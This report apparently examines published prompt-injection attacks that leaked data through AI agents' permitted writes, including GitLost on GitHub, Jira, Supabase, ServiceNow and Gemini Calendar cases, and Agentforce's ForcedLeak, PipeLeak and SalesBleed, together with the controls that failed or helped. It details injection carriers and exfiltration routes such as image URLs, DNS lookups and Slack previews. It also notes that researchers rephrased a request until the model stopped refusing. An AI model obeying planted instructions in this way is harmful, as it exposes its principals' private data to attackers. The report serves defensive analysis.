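Writes go through a system called safe outputs. While the agent runs, its connection to GitHub is read-only. To write something, it calls a second MCP server, which records the request without carrying it out. After the agent finishes, a series of fixed checks drops any kind of write that the team didn't declare in the settings, enforces a maximum number of writes, and removes unwanted content such as credentials and web addresses. A separate job, which has the write permission that the agent lacks, then carries out the remaining requests. According to GitHub's general documentation, an AI-based scan also looks for suspicious changes before anything is written.

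GitHub's *Safe Outputs* lists several dozen types of write actions that a team can declare, from adding a label to merging a pull request, including some that write to Jira or Azure DevOps. A workflow allowed to comment can post one comment per run unless the team raises the limit. The job can publish that comment without human review unless the team has arranged for one.

GitHub warned that a hijacked agent might find credentials and upload them to the web, or hide them in a public issue, pull request or comment. It might also overwhelm maintainers with pointless issues and pull requests, or add objectionable links and other content to a project. Keeping credentials out of the agent's container addresses credential theft, and the checks on writes mainly address the other harms.

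These examples don't include an agent that quotes a private file in a permitted comment, but GitHub acknowledged that even an agent without secrets could "transform repository data and invoke tools in unintended ways". Its answer at the time was to log activity in detail so that a team could reconstruct what had happened. It also promised further controls in the coming months that would account for whether a repository was public or private.

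### One issue, one comment

Sasi Levi, in *GitLost*, described Noma's test on 6 July 2026. The researchers used two repositories of their own, one public and one private, and a workflow that replied to issues in the public one. mcp.directory's *GitLost* reproduces the workflow's settings from the test repository, and they look cautious:

- The workflow started when someone assigned an issue, or when the owner started it by hand.
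- The agent had permission to read code, issues and pull requests.
- The only write it could request was a comment.

The agent used Claude Opus 4.6. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) names Copilot, but the settings specify Claude. The agent read from GitHub through the same open-source MCP server as in the Pacman case, but in read-only mode.

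The researchers opened an issue that looked like a sales executive's notes from a customer meeting. One of its points was a request for the contents of the private repository's readme. When the issue was assigned, the workflow started. The agent read the issue, fetched the readme files of both repositories, and requested a comment that answered the issue's points. The separate job posted this comment under the issue, where anyone on the internet could read it. According to SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026), the researchers also targeted a third repository, which was public and had no readme.

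The private readme held only a heading and a three-word description, so the test exposed nothing valuable, but it showed that text could move from a private repository to a public page without anyone approving it.

The attack depends on someone assigning the issue, and a stranger can open an issue in a public repository but normally can't assign it. Levi writes that a GitHub automation assigned the test issue, while mcp.directory reports that the researchers did it themselves. A real attacker would need the project to assign new issues automatically or a maintainer to assign the issue during routine work. Levi adds that the attack also worked with other triggers. A workflow that starts when an issue is opened would remove the obstacle.

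The model refused some versions of the request, so the researchers kept rewording the issue until it answered. An attacker can do the same, though a maintainer might notice the failed attempts. Noma had used a similar trick against a different product in April, according to SiliconANGLE. GitHub's scan of proposed writes was also active during the test, according to mcp.directory. If so, the scan let the comment through.

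### Where the private access came from

Published accounts of GitLost give different impressions of how exposed GitHub's customers were. Levi writes that an attacker only had to open an issue in a public repository of an organisation that used Agentic Workflows, then wait. Kiteworks, in *GitHub's AI Agent Leaked Private Code With One Word*, says that the workflow could read every other repository in the organisation to do its job. A reader could easily conclude that GitHub gives all such agents access to an organisation's private code.

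According to GitHub's reference for the reading tools, an agent can by default read only the repository in which its workflow runs and any public repository. GitHub's *Frequently Asked Questions* answers whether a workflow can read other repositories with "Not by default". To give the workflow access to another private repository, someone has to create a personal access token or set up a GitHub App (a registered program with its own permissions), then configure the workflow to use it. GitHub's *Using at Scale in Organizations* also says that this access requires explicit authentication.

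The researchers must therefore have supplied the access themselves. Levi lists read access to other repositories as part of the workflow's configuration, but the permissions in the settings reproduced above cover only the repository where the workflow runs. As mcp.directory points out, the agent could read the private readme because it had a separate credential with wider access.

Broad access is easy to overlook in a workflow file. GitHub's reference describes a reserved name under which a team can store a token, and the workflow then uses that token even though the file doesn't mention it. A colleague reviewing the file would see read-only permissions and permission to post a single comment, and would have to check the repository's stored secrets to find out how much the agent can read.

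The default is safer than it may look, because an agent working in a public repository can read little more than the stranger who wrote the issue. Even if the stranger deceives it, the agent has no private repository to quote from. The added token gives the agent access that the stranger lacks. A Hacker News commenter, quoted by mcp.directory, proposed as a general rule that an agent should have no permission that the person using it lacks.

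Teams have reasons to add a token anyway. An agent that sorts bug reports for a public application may need to check a private library that the application depends on, and one token for all repositories is less work than a separate token for each. Since June 2026, workflows have been able to run on the token that Actions creates automatically, according to GitHub's *Agentic workflows no longer need a personal access token* (2026). Teams therefore have one less reason to store a personal token, but an agent that reads other private repositories still needs an extra credential.

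A team that needs a broad token can use the workflow's settings to restrict the agent to the current repository, to public repositories, or to a list of repositories. If the team doesn't choose a restriction, the agent can read everything the token covers. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* explains that such filters can only narrow a token's access.

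A January 2026 change to GitHub's documentation described a stronger default, in which workflows in public repositories automatically run in lockdown mode and cannot use a token's access to private repositories. With that protection on, the agent in Noma's test could not have fetched the private readme. The converted workflow that mcp.directory reproduces takes its list of permitted repositories from a value set during the run, so the file doesn't reveal whether the protection was on. The current reference still describes an automatic filter for public repositories, but that filter depends on how much GitHub trusts the content, and the setting for repositories defaults to "all".

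### What each control did

The fixed controls around the agent worked as configured during the test.

| Control | What it allowed | What happened in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Access token | Reading the public and the private repository | The agent read a file in each |
| GitHub MCP server | Reading only | The agent changed nothing in either repository |
| Firewall | Connections to approved destinations | The agent didn't need any other destination |
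| Declared writes | One comment | The agent requested one comment |
| Content checks | Text without credentials or unwanted addresses | The private readme contained neither |
| Separate job | Posting a comment that had passed the checks | It posted the comment under the public issue |

The firewall had even less opportunity to stop this leak than the one around Copilot Agent, which handled the agent's push. Here the agent passed its comment to another program in the workflow, and a job outside the agent's container sent it to GitHub. The container's allowlist doesn't apply to that job, which needs access to GitHub to post the comment.

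The workflow's declared writes limited the agent to posting comments, but did not limit who could read them. The same setting permits comments in both private and public repositories, and this issue was in a public one.

The setting also didn't restrict what the comment could contain. According to mcp.directory, one control governed which repositories the agent could read and another governed which actions it could request, but neither checked where the comment's text came from. Like GitHub's secret scanning in the Pacman case, the content checks could catch a working key but not ordinary text from a private repository.

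Limiting the workflow to one comment protects maintainers from spam but does little to protect data, because a single write can hold a lot of text. GitHub allows up to 65,000 characters in the body of each issue a workflow creates, which is enough for many source files. An attacker who wants more can open another issue and start the workflow again.

GitHub's design reduced the damage an attacker could do. In Noma's test, the agent could not alter the private repository, post twenty comments or collect the keys that the agents in Comment and Control exposed. Only the model's own refusals and the AI-based scan could have detected that the comment itself was a leak, and both rely on a model's judgement.

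### Stopping the comment before it appears

SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability Exposes GitHub Agentic Workflows to Prompt Injection* summarises Noma's advice to organisations, which is to treat everything users write as untrusted, clean it before it reaches the agent, give the agent the fewest permissions it can work with, and restrict what it can post in public. The advice on permissions is the most dependable because, like Invariant Labs' one-repository rule, it keeps the private text from reaching the agent. Vijendra Malhotra, a technology executive quoted in InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026), advises treating every private repository that an agent can read as "one well-crafted issue away from public". That is a sensible assumption for a workflow that answers strangers, but too strong for one that only employees can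 trigger.

Cleaning the input would have helped less, because the request in Noma's issue was an ordinary, visible question with no invisible characters or disguised commands for a filter to remove.

Safe outputs also make it practical to intervene late. Unlike the setup in the Pacman case, an agentic workflow holds its writes until the agent has finished, and by then the logs list the tools the agent called. mcp.directory recommends an alert whenever an agent reads a repository other than the one that triggered it. A team that connected this alert to the waiting comment could hold the comment back before anyone outside saw it.

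mcp.directory also recommends that a person approve public comments from any workflow that outsiders can trigger. The reviewer would need to know that the second readme came from a private repository, which the comment itself might not make obvious. Approval also costs the team some of the time that the workflow was supposed to save, although reading one proposed comment is much quicker than confirming every tool call.

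### GitHub's response

Noma reported the problem to GitHub and published its findings with GitHub's knowledge, according to SiliconANGLE. Noma didn't expect a code change to solve the problem and proposed a warning in the documentation about sharing keys between repositories. In early July, The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* reported that GitHub had not added the warning or replied to questions from the technology news site The Register.

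GitHub appears to have changed the documentation later that month. *GitLost* (Callahan, 2026) reports that the new version describes the vulnerable configuration, but that GitHub published no security advisory, CVE or public statement. The recommended precautions include limiting each token to one repository, restricting whose content the agent acts on and having a person review its output. Kiteworks also reports the update and says Noma considers the underlying design flaw unresolved.

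Several developers commented on the test issue that the researchers had created the danger by giving the agent a token for private repositories, against GitHub's advice to grant a workflow only the access it needs. mcp.directory agrees that the researchers chose this configuration, but argues that a demonstration has to set up the condition it tests and that some organisations have probably made the same choice.

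No one has published a count of workflows that combine a public trigger, a broad token and permission to comment. According to *GitHub Prompt Injection Exposed Private Repos via Issues* (Cross, 2026), there were no confirmed reports of attackers using GitLost against a real organisation as of September 2026.

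## Ticket replies, business records and calendar entries

GitLost put a private file on a public page, where its owner or anyone else might have noticed it. When a company replies to a support ticket, the only outside reader is usually the customer who opened it. If that customer is the attacker, no other outsider will see the evidence.

### A customer's ticket in Jira Service Management

Jira Service Management is the version of Jira that companies use as a help desk. Customers file requests through a web portal, and employees handle them inside the company's own Jira. In June 2025, a month after Atlassian released its MCP server, three researchers at the security company Cato Networks showed how a customer could exploit Jira Service Management when it is used with that server.

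*PoC Attack Targeting Atlassian's Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (Waizel, Attiya and Bamberger, 2025) describes an attack that begins when a customer submits a ticket containing instructions for an AI agent. A support engineer then uses Claude, connected to Jira through the MCP server, to process the ticket. Claude follows the customer's instructions with the engineer's permissions, collects internal data that the customer should never see, and writes it into the ticket, where the customer reads it.

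The attacker never connects to the MCP server, and the engineer does nothing unusual. Asking the agent to summarize the ticket can be enough to trigger the attack. The summary doesn't require writing to Jira, but an agent with a tool for adding comments can use it during any task.

Help desk portals take messages from outsiders, and the researchers found many of them with a simple web search. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Warn of 'Living off AI' Attacks* describes the attacker as an anonymous external user, which fits a portal that accepts requests from anyone. A company that accepts requests only from known customers has fewer potential attackers, though someone could still take over a customer's account.

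Waizel and colleagues give no success rate and name no victims. They also outline a hypothetical attack that uses the agent's writes to get into a company. A criminal takes over a business partner's email account and files a request. The agent handling the request comments on every open Jira issue with a link to a fake Confluence page. When an employee follows the link, malware infects their computer.

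Cato suggests using a rule in its own security product to block MCP calls that create, add or edit something, or to raise an alert about them. Blocking them would have stopped the theft, but it would also stop the agent from answering any customer. Alerts would also fire for every legitimate reply. Willison (2025) proposes a narrower rule in *PoC Attack Targeting Atlassian’s Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, which would require a person to confirm any reply that an attacker might be able to see. He doubted that Atlassian could fix the server, because the server met all three of his conditions for theft.

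In an undated note to customers, Atlassian calls using AI applications with its products "a customer-elected action". It names prompt injection as a risk and suggests precautions, including giving an agent only the tools it needs, logging its actions, and having a person approve anything that changes data. The note doesn't mention Cato's demonstration or announce a change to the server.

Approval could work well here. An engineer who asked for a summary has a good reason to refuse when asked to approve a comment. If the job is to answer the ticket, the engineer expects a comment, so they have to read the text and know who will receive it.

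### Which comments the customer can read

According to Atlassian's *Communicate with customers and team members on work items using comments*, an employee commenting on a ticket chooses between "Reply to customer", which everyone on the ticket can read, and "Add internal note", which only the team can read.

Agents that used Atlassian's MCP server in early 2026 apparently couldn't write internal notes on tickets. Dejan (2026), in *MCP Server for JSM*, describes building an agent to sort incoming tickets and write the first responses. Every comment the agent wrote went to the customer and triggered an email notification, so the team couldn't let it leave a note for colleagues about a known bug. Another user replied that internal notes were not possible and linked to an open feature request.

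A developer's request to Atlassian, *Claude MCP enhancement*, explains that the server's comment tool used Jira's general programming interface, while internal notes require a separate interface for service desks. A reply in another developer thread, *MCP tool addCommentToJiraIssue cannot create or update public comments*, adds that comments made through the general interface are public by default.

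These are users' reports, but they agree with one another. Atlassian has since released a new version of the server. Atlassian's *Supported tools* describes the current comment tool only as a way to add or edit a comment, without mentioning who will read it. In October 2026 the company added twelve tools for service desk requests. Kira (2026), in *Claude for Jira Service Management*, found that none of them posts a reply or an internal note, so an agent still has to use the general comment tool.

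Kira, who works for a company that sells a competing agent, concludes that readers can't tell from the documentation whether a comment will reach the customer. That is a fair reading of the tool list. Kira also says the official server can't reply to customers, which is hard to reconcile with Dejan's experience in March.

The uncertainty makes human approval less reliable. If the application shows the engineer a ticket number and the proposed text, the engineer may mistake the comment for a note to colleagues and approve it. A safer design would save each comment as an internal note until an employee releases it.

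Agents also have ready access to the tools for both halves of the attack. On 28 October 2026, Atlassian (2026) announced that the tool for listing a ticket's comments now appears directly in the set agents receive when they connect. The tool for adding comments was already in that set.

### A support thread in a Supabase database

A team at General Analysis demonstrated a similar theft in mid-2025 using Supabase, a service that hosts databases for other companies' applications. Willison (2025) quotes the scenario in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*. A developer has built a support application on Supabase and asks Cursor, a code editor with an AI agent, to list the latest tickets. In one ticket, a customer has written instructions for the agent. The agent follows them, reading a private table of access tokens and inserting its contents as a new message in the customer's ticket.

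The customer then only has to refresh the page to see the tokens, according to Pomerium's *When AI Has Root*. The database's rules limited customers to creating their own tickets and messages and kept human support staff from opening the table of tokens, but the developer's agent connected with a key that bypassed those rules.

In Jira, the agent used a tool meant for commenting on tickets. Supabase's server has no such tool, but the agent used its tool for running database commands to add a row to a table, and the developer's own application displayed that row to the customer as a message. Someone who checked the server's list of tools for a way to contact outsiders would not have found one, because who saw the row depended on an application separate from the server.

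Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) reports that the company knew of no customer who had suffered a leak through MCP. Supabase had tried wrapping query results in warnings telling the model not to follow instructions found in the data, and had experimented with software to detect dangerous content. It concluded that these measures reduced the risk but did not remove it. Its main advice is never to connect agents to a database that serves real customers, but only to development databases or anonymised data, where an agent that follows a stranger's instructions has no real tokens to reveal.

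Supabase also admits that many people who build software with AI have no separate test database and work directly on the live one. A read-only connection may be the most useful protection for them.

### What a read-only connection leaves open

Supabase says that in read-only mode, the server runs every database command as a user who cannot change anything. The mode also switches off other tools that make changes, such as creating projects or deploying code. In General Analysis's scenario, the command to insert a message would have failed, so the customer would have received nothing. Supabase recommends the mode and includes it in the connection address its dashboard generates, but a developer who types the basic address gets write access.

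The agent can still read the table of tokens. Once the tokens are in the model's context, they can leak through anything else the agent can do. The same session may include a GitHub connection that can post comments, or the application may load an image whose address contains a token. A coding agent can also write a token into a project file that the developer later publishes. Read-only access on one connection doesn't restrict the others, so the user has to check those too.

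A person can also pass the data on. Supabase considers prompt injection the main concern even in read-only mode, because the agent may include private data in its answer. The attacker gains nothing if only the developer reads that answer, but if the developer asked for a draft reply and pastes it into the ticket without reading it closely, the customer receives the data.

Supabase now describes the ticket attack in its documentation and recommends that users review the details of each tool call before approving it. In its 2025 post, Supabase also advises them to make sure no part of the call is off screen, where an attacker could hide the important part.

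Atlassian's customers can get a similar effect because administrators grant read and write access separately. Removing write access to Jira would have blocked the comment in Cato's demonstration but still let the engineer ask for summaries. This setting suits a team that writes its own replies, but it rules out an agent like the one Dejan was building.

### A ticket description in ServiceNow

Business software stores much of its information in record fields, such as a ticket's description or an order's status. An agent that can edit a field can leak data through it to an attacker who can open the record. The best-documented example comes from ServiceNow, a platform companies use for IT requests and other internal work.

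In November 2025, The Hacker News (2025) reported research by Aaron Costello, then head of security research at AppOmni, which sells security for business software. He set up two of ServiceNow's ready-made agents so that only an administrator could use them. One sorted and summarised incident tickets, and the other could read, create and update records.

Costello also created an ordinary user who could file tickets but couldn't read anyone else's. That user filed a ticket and put instructions in its description for any agent reading it to fetch another ticket's description and copy it into this one. When the administrator ran the sorting agent on the ticket, the platform called the record agent to do what the sorting agent could not. The agents ran with the administrator's permissions, so the copying succeeded. The ordinary user then opened their own ticket and read the other ticket's description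 there.

ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout the attack. The attack relied on a feature called agent discovery, which lets agents find one another and share work. By default, ServiceNow puts agents from the same chat channel into one team and makes them discoverable. The company told Costello that this behaviour was intended and updated its documentation.

In this test the data left through an edited field, without a comment or message. But the attacker had an account on the company's ServiceNow system, so the test shows a leak from one user to another, much like the Azure DevOps case. On a system set up to send mail, Costello also got agents to email the contents of records. An email can reach an outsider, but sending one is a different write action from editing a field.

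AppOmni recommends that companies group agents into small, single-purpose teams and have a person supervise any tool that changes records or sends email. With separate teams, the sorting agent would have had no helper that could edit the ticket. Supervision is less certain to work, because the administrator had asked about that ticket and might see nothing odd in an update to it unless they read the new description, which would reveal the attack.

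### A meeting summary in Google Calendar

A calendar entry also has fields that some people can read and others can't. In January 2026 the security company Miggo disclosed a way to steal the details of private meetings through Gemini, Google's AI assistant. Security Boulevard's *Exploiting Google Gemini to Abuse Calendar Invites Illustrates AI Threats* (2026) quotes Miggo's report at length.

The attacker sent the target an invitation with instructions in the event's description. Nothing happened until the target asked Gemini an everyday question, such as whether they were free on Saturday. To answer, Gemini loaded the relevant events, including the attacker's. It then created a new event, wrote a summary of the target's meetings on a particular day into the description, and told the target that the time was free.

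Google's *Create & manage your calendar events with Gemini Apps* presents creating and changing events as ordinary uses of the assistant. Miggo's head of research, Liad Eliyahu, similarly says the instructions could have passed for a user's own request. A filter that looks for suspicious wording would have had little to flag.

Published accounts differ on who could read the new event. SecurityWeek's *Weaponized Invite Enabled Calendar Data Theft via Google Gemini* reports without qualification that the attacker could. Security Boulevard quotes Miggo as saying that the attacker could see it "in many enterprise calendar configurations". Neither account names the settings. Companies often let colleagues see each other's calendars. If Miggo had this in mind, the most likely attacker is someone inside the company, because a stranger who can send an invitation doesn't normally see what else is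 on the recipient's calendar.

Google confirmed the flaw and has mitigated it.

The evidence that stolen data can leave through record fields is still thin. The ServiceNow attacker already had an account, and the calendar attacker needed to be able to see the target's calendar, so neither case shows a complete outsider reading stolen data from a field. Such a leak is plausible, though, wherever a company lets customers look up their own records online and lets an agent edit those records.

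### Who reads each write

In all four cases, settings or software outside the agent determined who could read what it wrote.

| What the agent wrote | Who could read it | What determined this |
|---|---|---|
| Comment on a Jira ticket | The customer who filed the ticket | Whether Jira treated the comment as a reply or an internal note |
| New row in a Supabase table | The customer whose ticket it referred to | The developer's application, which displayed the row |
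| Description of a ServiceNow ticket | The user who filed the ticket | Access rules that let users read their own tickets |
| Event in Google Calendar | Anyone who could see the target's event details | The calendar's sharing settings |

A control that checks only a request's destination can't distinguish these audiences. In Atlassian's service desk interface, according to Kira, a single true-or-false value in the request body determines whether a comment is a public reply or an internal note. Both requests go to the same address. A control that can read the body could at least check that value.

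In the other cases, reading the body wouldn't show who will see the text. The command sent to Supabase names a table but doesn't indicate that an application shows the table to customers. The ServiceNow update identifies a ticket but doesn't list the people allowed to open it. A new calendar event may inherit sharing settings that someone chose years earlier. To find out who will see the text, a control has to query the service or, with Supabase, account for how the application works.

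The audience for a ticket comment can also change while the agent's task stays the same. In July 2025 the University of Waterloo changed Jira Service Management so that the comment box on a resolved ticket defaults to a customer reply instead of an internal note. Chauhan (2025), in *Default Comment Changed to “Reply to Customer” on Resolution*, explains that the university wanted fewer missed responses. The change is sensible for a help desk, but an employee used to the old default could now send a private remark to a customer. It affects the screen that employees use, not necessarily an agent's connection.

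Some agents can change who is able to read a document. Atlassian puts the tool that turns on a public link for a Confluence page in the same permission group as the tools for editing pages. An administrator who lets an agent edit internal documents therefore also lets it share them with anyone who has the link, unless other settings prevent this. Atlassian's server separates read, write and destructive calls so that applications can ask for confirmation when needed, but it has no separate category for writes that outsiders can read.

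## Three leaks from one CRM agent: Salesforce Agentforce

Salesforce sells customer relationship management (CRM) software, which companies use to keep records of their customers, sales and potential customers. Agentforce is its platform for building AI agents that read those records, draft messages and carry out tasks. Between September 2025 and September 2026, three security companies each published a way for an outsider to extract customer data through Agentforce. They named the attacks ForcedLeak, PipeLeak and SalesBleed. All three began with the same kind of web form, and Salesforce changed the product after each one.

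### Web-to-Lead forms

A lead is a person or company that might become a customer. Salesforce's Web-to-Lead feature lets a company put a form on its public website where visitors leave their contact details and questions. Each submission becomes a record in the customer database. Companies often use these forms for conferences and marketing campaigns, according to *ForcedLeak*, a Noma Security report reposted by Nytro (2025).

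An attacker fills in the form like any other visitor and includes instructions for an AI agent. The instructions take effect only when an employee asks an Agentforce agent to deal with the new lead. The agent then reads the whole record, including the instructions, and can use its own access to look up other records without the attacker ever logging in to Salesforce.

Most fields on the form are too short for this. Noma found that the fields for names, company and email address hold 40 to 80 characters, but the description field holds 42,000.

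Cato's attack on Jira also began with a stranger's message, but a help desk can limit its portal to existing customers. A sales form has to accept messages from people the company doesn't know yet. The planted record also stays in the database after the first attempt. Antipov (2026) points out in *Один вредоносный лид против всей CRM* that each new request about the lead gives the instructions another chance to work.

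### ForcedLeak: an allowed domain for five dollars

Noma, the company that later disclosed GitLost, reported ForcedLeak to Salesforce on 28 July 2025 and published it on 25 September. The researchers first checked whether an Agentforce agent would answer a question about mixing colours, and it did. Noma counts these off-topic answers among the weaknesses behind the attack. This weakness was probably minor, since the question used to extract data was about other leads' email addresses, a normal topic for a sales agent.

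The researchers then submitted a lead whose description looked like a list of a customer's questions. One asked for the leads' email addresses, and another asked for an image whose URL would contain the answer. An employee told the agent to check this lead, answer its questions and draft an email with the results. That wording helped the attack because it told the agent to answer the attacker's questions. The attack might have failed if the employee had asked only for a one-line summary. But salespeople do answer leads' questions, so the scenario is realistic.

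The agent looked up the email addresses and put them into the image's URL. When the browser requested the image, the researchers' server logged the data. Willison, in *ForcedLeak*, calls this a "classic" image leak. Salesforce already had a defence against it, a Content Security Policy that let the browser load images only from about twenty listed domains. Noma writes that the theft would have been impossible without a way around that policy.

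One of the listed domains had a name that sounded like a Salesforce service, but its registration had expired, so anyone could register it. Noma bought it for $5. The browser still allowed requests to the domain because a Content Security Policy lists domain names but not their owners.

The policy therefore worked as configured, but Salesforce had assumed that every domain on the list still belonged to someone it trusted. This mistake is easy to miss because an unused entry doesn't cause page errors. To avoid it, a company has to check the domain registrations regularly and delete entries it no longer needs. Even that would not have made this list fully reliable, because it also included commercial hosting services that sell to the general public.

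### How Trusted URLs redacts a link

Salesforce acknowledged Noma's report on 31 July 2025 and later regained control of the expired domain. On 8 September it began enforcing its Trusted URLs control for Agentforce and Einstein AI features, according to Martin (2025), in *Agentforce Web-to-Lead Vulnerability Exposed*. A spokesperson said the company's patches "prevent output in Agentforce agents from being sent to untrusted URLs".

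PromptArmor's *One key way Salesforce mitigates AI risk* explains how the control works in Agentforce's chat window. Before the agent's answer appears, Salesforce's software replaces any web address that isn't on the trusted list with a fixed marker, so the employee can see that something is missing. If the address belonged to an image, the browser can't request it. The software also checks addresses in HTML and in styling code, which can load background images.

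Redaction covers more than the image rule in Salesforce's Content Security Policy because it removes a link from an agent's answer before an employee can click on it. The image rule doesn't stop that click, which can lead to a fake login page or send stolen data to the attacker.

The control still depends on a list, and a company must add each outside site its agents need to link to. PromptArmor advises against broad entries for sites where the public can post content. It also recommends using the same settings page to block images from any domain that doesn't need to supply them. An employee could then follow a link to a trusted partner's website, but the browser wouldn't automatically load images from it.

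PromptArmor describes another setting that replaces sensitive data with placeholders before the text reaches the language model. Administrators can apply it to recognisable patterns, such as email addresses and company names, or to chosen database fields. A deceived agent then has only the placeholder to put into an address. This protects the data itself, which redaction doesn't, but a company must decide in advance which data to hide. An agent also can't do much with a sales record if most of it is masked.

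Redaction works only if the data leaves in a web address in the agent's answer and the software recognises that address. The next attack on Agentforce used a tool. PromptArmor notes that redaction doesn't cover the agent's ability to call tools, which needs other defences, such as human approval.

### PipeLeak: the agent sends an email

In April 2026, Capsule Security published an attack on Agentforce that needed no link or image. An outsider put instructions into a public lead form, and an employee later asked the agent to review the lead. The agent then retrieved lead records with one of its ordinary functions and emailed them to an outside address, according to a report from the trade publication CSO, reposted by longform.social.

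In PipeLeak, the stolen records are in the body of an email, so anyone who receives it can read them. Redacting web addresses in the chat window doesn't stop this leak, because the employee's browser never has to load anything. Salesforce designed its earlier fix assuming that data would leave through the agent's displayed answer, which PipeLeak doesn't use.

A maintainer can delete a comment in the GitHub cases, possibly before anyone has read it, but a company can't reliably recall an email from an attacker's mailbox. As with a ticket reply, the attacker is the only outsider who sees the email.

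A list of approved recipients would be hard to maintain for this kind of agent. A new lead usually has an email address the company has never seen, and the agent exists to answer such people. An attacker can leave a working address on the form and wait for the reply. A rule that lets the agent write only to the lead it is handling would block messages to other addresses, but it would still permit a reply to the attacker's own lead. To stop the leak, the rule would also have to limit which records the agent may quote.

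Capsule's researchers took many records at once and found no limit on how much data the agent would send, according to the website Claw Times. A cap of a few records could reduce the loss. It would probably cause less trouble here than in a tool for sales reports, because an agent answering one lead seldom needs the details of a hundred others.

Salesforce said that it had "remediated the specific scenario described" and that a person must now confirm email actions by default. The first measure covers only the reported scenario, but the confirmation requirement applies however an attacker words the instructions. It gives an employee a chance to notice that a reply to one prospective customer contains other customers' details, though someone who approves dozens of routine replies a day may miss it. A company that wants its agent to answer leads overnight also has a reason to switch the confirmation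 off.

### ShareLeak in Microsoft's Copilot Studio

Capsule found a similar flaw in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's platform for building agents, and called it ShareLeak. The attack started with a form in SharePoint, Microsoft's system for sharing information within a company. An attacker wrote instructions in the form's public comment field and made them look like a message from the system that runs the agent. When the agent processed the submission, it could disclose company data to the attacker.

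Microsoft treated the flaw as a conventional vulnerability and gave it a CVE identifier. According to Claw Times, Microsoft fixed it on 15 January 2026. The fix was on Microsoft's own systems, so customers had nothing to install. Microsoft published the public record, *Copilot Studio Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), on 22 January, and Capsule published its account of both leaks three months later.

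Claw Times also reports that data still left after Microsoft's patch, but the other records don't support this. STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-21520* (2026) lists an official fix and no known exploitation, and the CSO report says users needed to take no further action. OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, records patches from both Microsoft and Salesforce. Capsule's original demonstration led to the patch, so it can't show whether data still left afterward. The claim remains unconfirmed without a description of a successful test after 15 January.

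Copilot Studio may still be vulnerable to a differently worded injection. According to the OECD entry, such flaws are hard to fully mitigate. The same caution applies to Salesforce's fix, but a general weakness in language models isn't evidence that a particular fix failed.

### SalesBleed: an address the redaction missed

On 24 September 2026, about a year after ForcedLeak, the security company Zenity published SalesBleed. As in ForcedLeak, researchers planted instructions through a Web-to-Lead form, and data left in a web address. This time the attackers' domain wasn't on any list of trusted addresses, but the instructions produced an address that Salesforce's redaction failed to remove.

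According to Antipov, the software that checked for untrusted addresses mishandled certain domain endings and special sequences of characters. Such checks are difficult to get right because there are more than a thousand domain endings, such as .com and .org, and browsers accept many unusual ways of writing an address. If the software misses an address that the browser recognizes, the browser may contact a server that the list was supposed to exclude.

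Salesforce's fix after ForcedLeak depended on the software recognising every address in an answer. An address it missed would never be checked against the list of trusted domains, however accurate that list was. A stricter design would show the answer as plain text and turn only approved addresses into links or images. Any address the software misread would then remain plain text.

*Salesforce Agentforceの「SalesBleed」脆弱性* (三村, 2026) reports that the agent in Zenity's test could read the accounts table as well as leads. Salesforce customers use that table to keep information about the companies they do business with. The researchers took company names, deal sizes and email addresses. Zenity says the injection could have requested "anything the subagent's Query Records tool can reach", which in a typical setup also includes contacts (quoted in Poireault, 2026, *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce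 Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk*).

An agent with access only to the lead it was handling could have disclosed far less. This restriction resembles Invariant Labs' rule of one repository per session and has a similar drawback. A salesperson may reasonably want the agent to check whether a new lead works for an existing customer, which requires access to the accounts.

Zenity and the press call the attack "zero-click", meaning nobody has to click a malicious link. An employee still has to ask the agent to process the lead, or the company has to let the agent do so as part of its normal operation.

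According to Antipov, Agentforce could also display a notice that its security policies had blocked the content, even though the request with the data had already gone out. This may be worse than no notice, because an employee who believes the system stopped the attack has little reason to ask for an investigation, and the planted lead stays in the database for the next colleague to open.

### Why a name lookup comes before the page

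Poireault describes the technique in SalesBleed as exfiltration through the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates names into the numerical addresses computers use to connect to one another. Links and image URLs usually contain a server's name, so a browser has to look up the server's numerical address before it can request a picture.

The browser sends the name to a resolver, a lookup service that an internet provider or the user's company often runs. If the resolver doesn't have the answer stored, it queries a name server that the domain's owner chose. The answer travels back the same way, and only then can the browser connect to the web server and request the picture.

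A domain's owner can create subdomains, such as shop.example.com and help.example.com. The owner's name server can answer for all of them, so it may receive the full name that a browser looks up. If an injection has led the agent to put customer data in a subdomain, the owner can find that data in the name server's log, even if the browser never requests a page or an image.

A control that blocks only the request after the DNS lookup therefore acts too late. Some browsers also look up names before the user clicks a link, so that the page opens faster. An egress filter that checks only the destination of each connection may not help either, because the browser sends its DNS query to the usual resolver, which passes it on. To catch the leak, a company has to examine the names in the queries.

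A full domain name can't be much longer than 250 characters, so a single lookup can carry far less than one of PipeLeak's emails, though still enough for a company's name and the size of a deal. An attacker who wants a whole customer table would need many lookups, which gives a company that monitors lookups a better chance of noticing the theft.

In Antipov's slightly different account, the data is in an image address, and the browser contacts the attacker's server to fetch the picture. This is compatible with Poireault's account, because the browser has to look up the server's name before it can fetch anything. In either case, the leak depended on the flaw in the checking software, because the browser would have had no name to look up if the software had removed the address.

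### Slack previews and unconfirmed replies

Zenity also found a route through Slack, the workplace chat service that Salesforce owns. When a message contains a link, Slack automatically fetches the linked page to show a preview. If the link points to the attacker's server and contains stolen data, the server receives the data with Slack's request, and again nobody has to click.

Slack fetches the preview itself, so a rule in the employee's browser doesn't apply to the request. Sending the message as plain text wouldn't be enough either, because Slack turns addresses in messages into links. Either the safeguard has to remove the address before the message reaches Slack, or Slack has to not fetch previews for addresses an agent wrote.

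A third problem involved the tool that lets Agentforce reply in a Slack conversation. The agent could post without asking the employee to confirm, and the message didn't clearly show who had prompted it. An outsider who had planted a lead could use this to send the employee's colleagues a deceptive link under the agent's name. Antipov and 三村 describe this as phishing, in which an attacker tricks people into opening a malicious page or giving up a password. A successful message could help the attacker get further into the company, although the phishing itself isn't a data leak.

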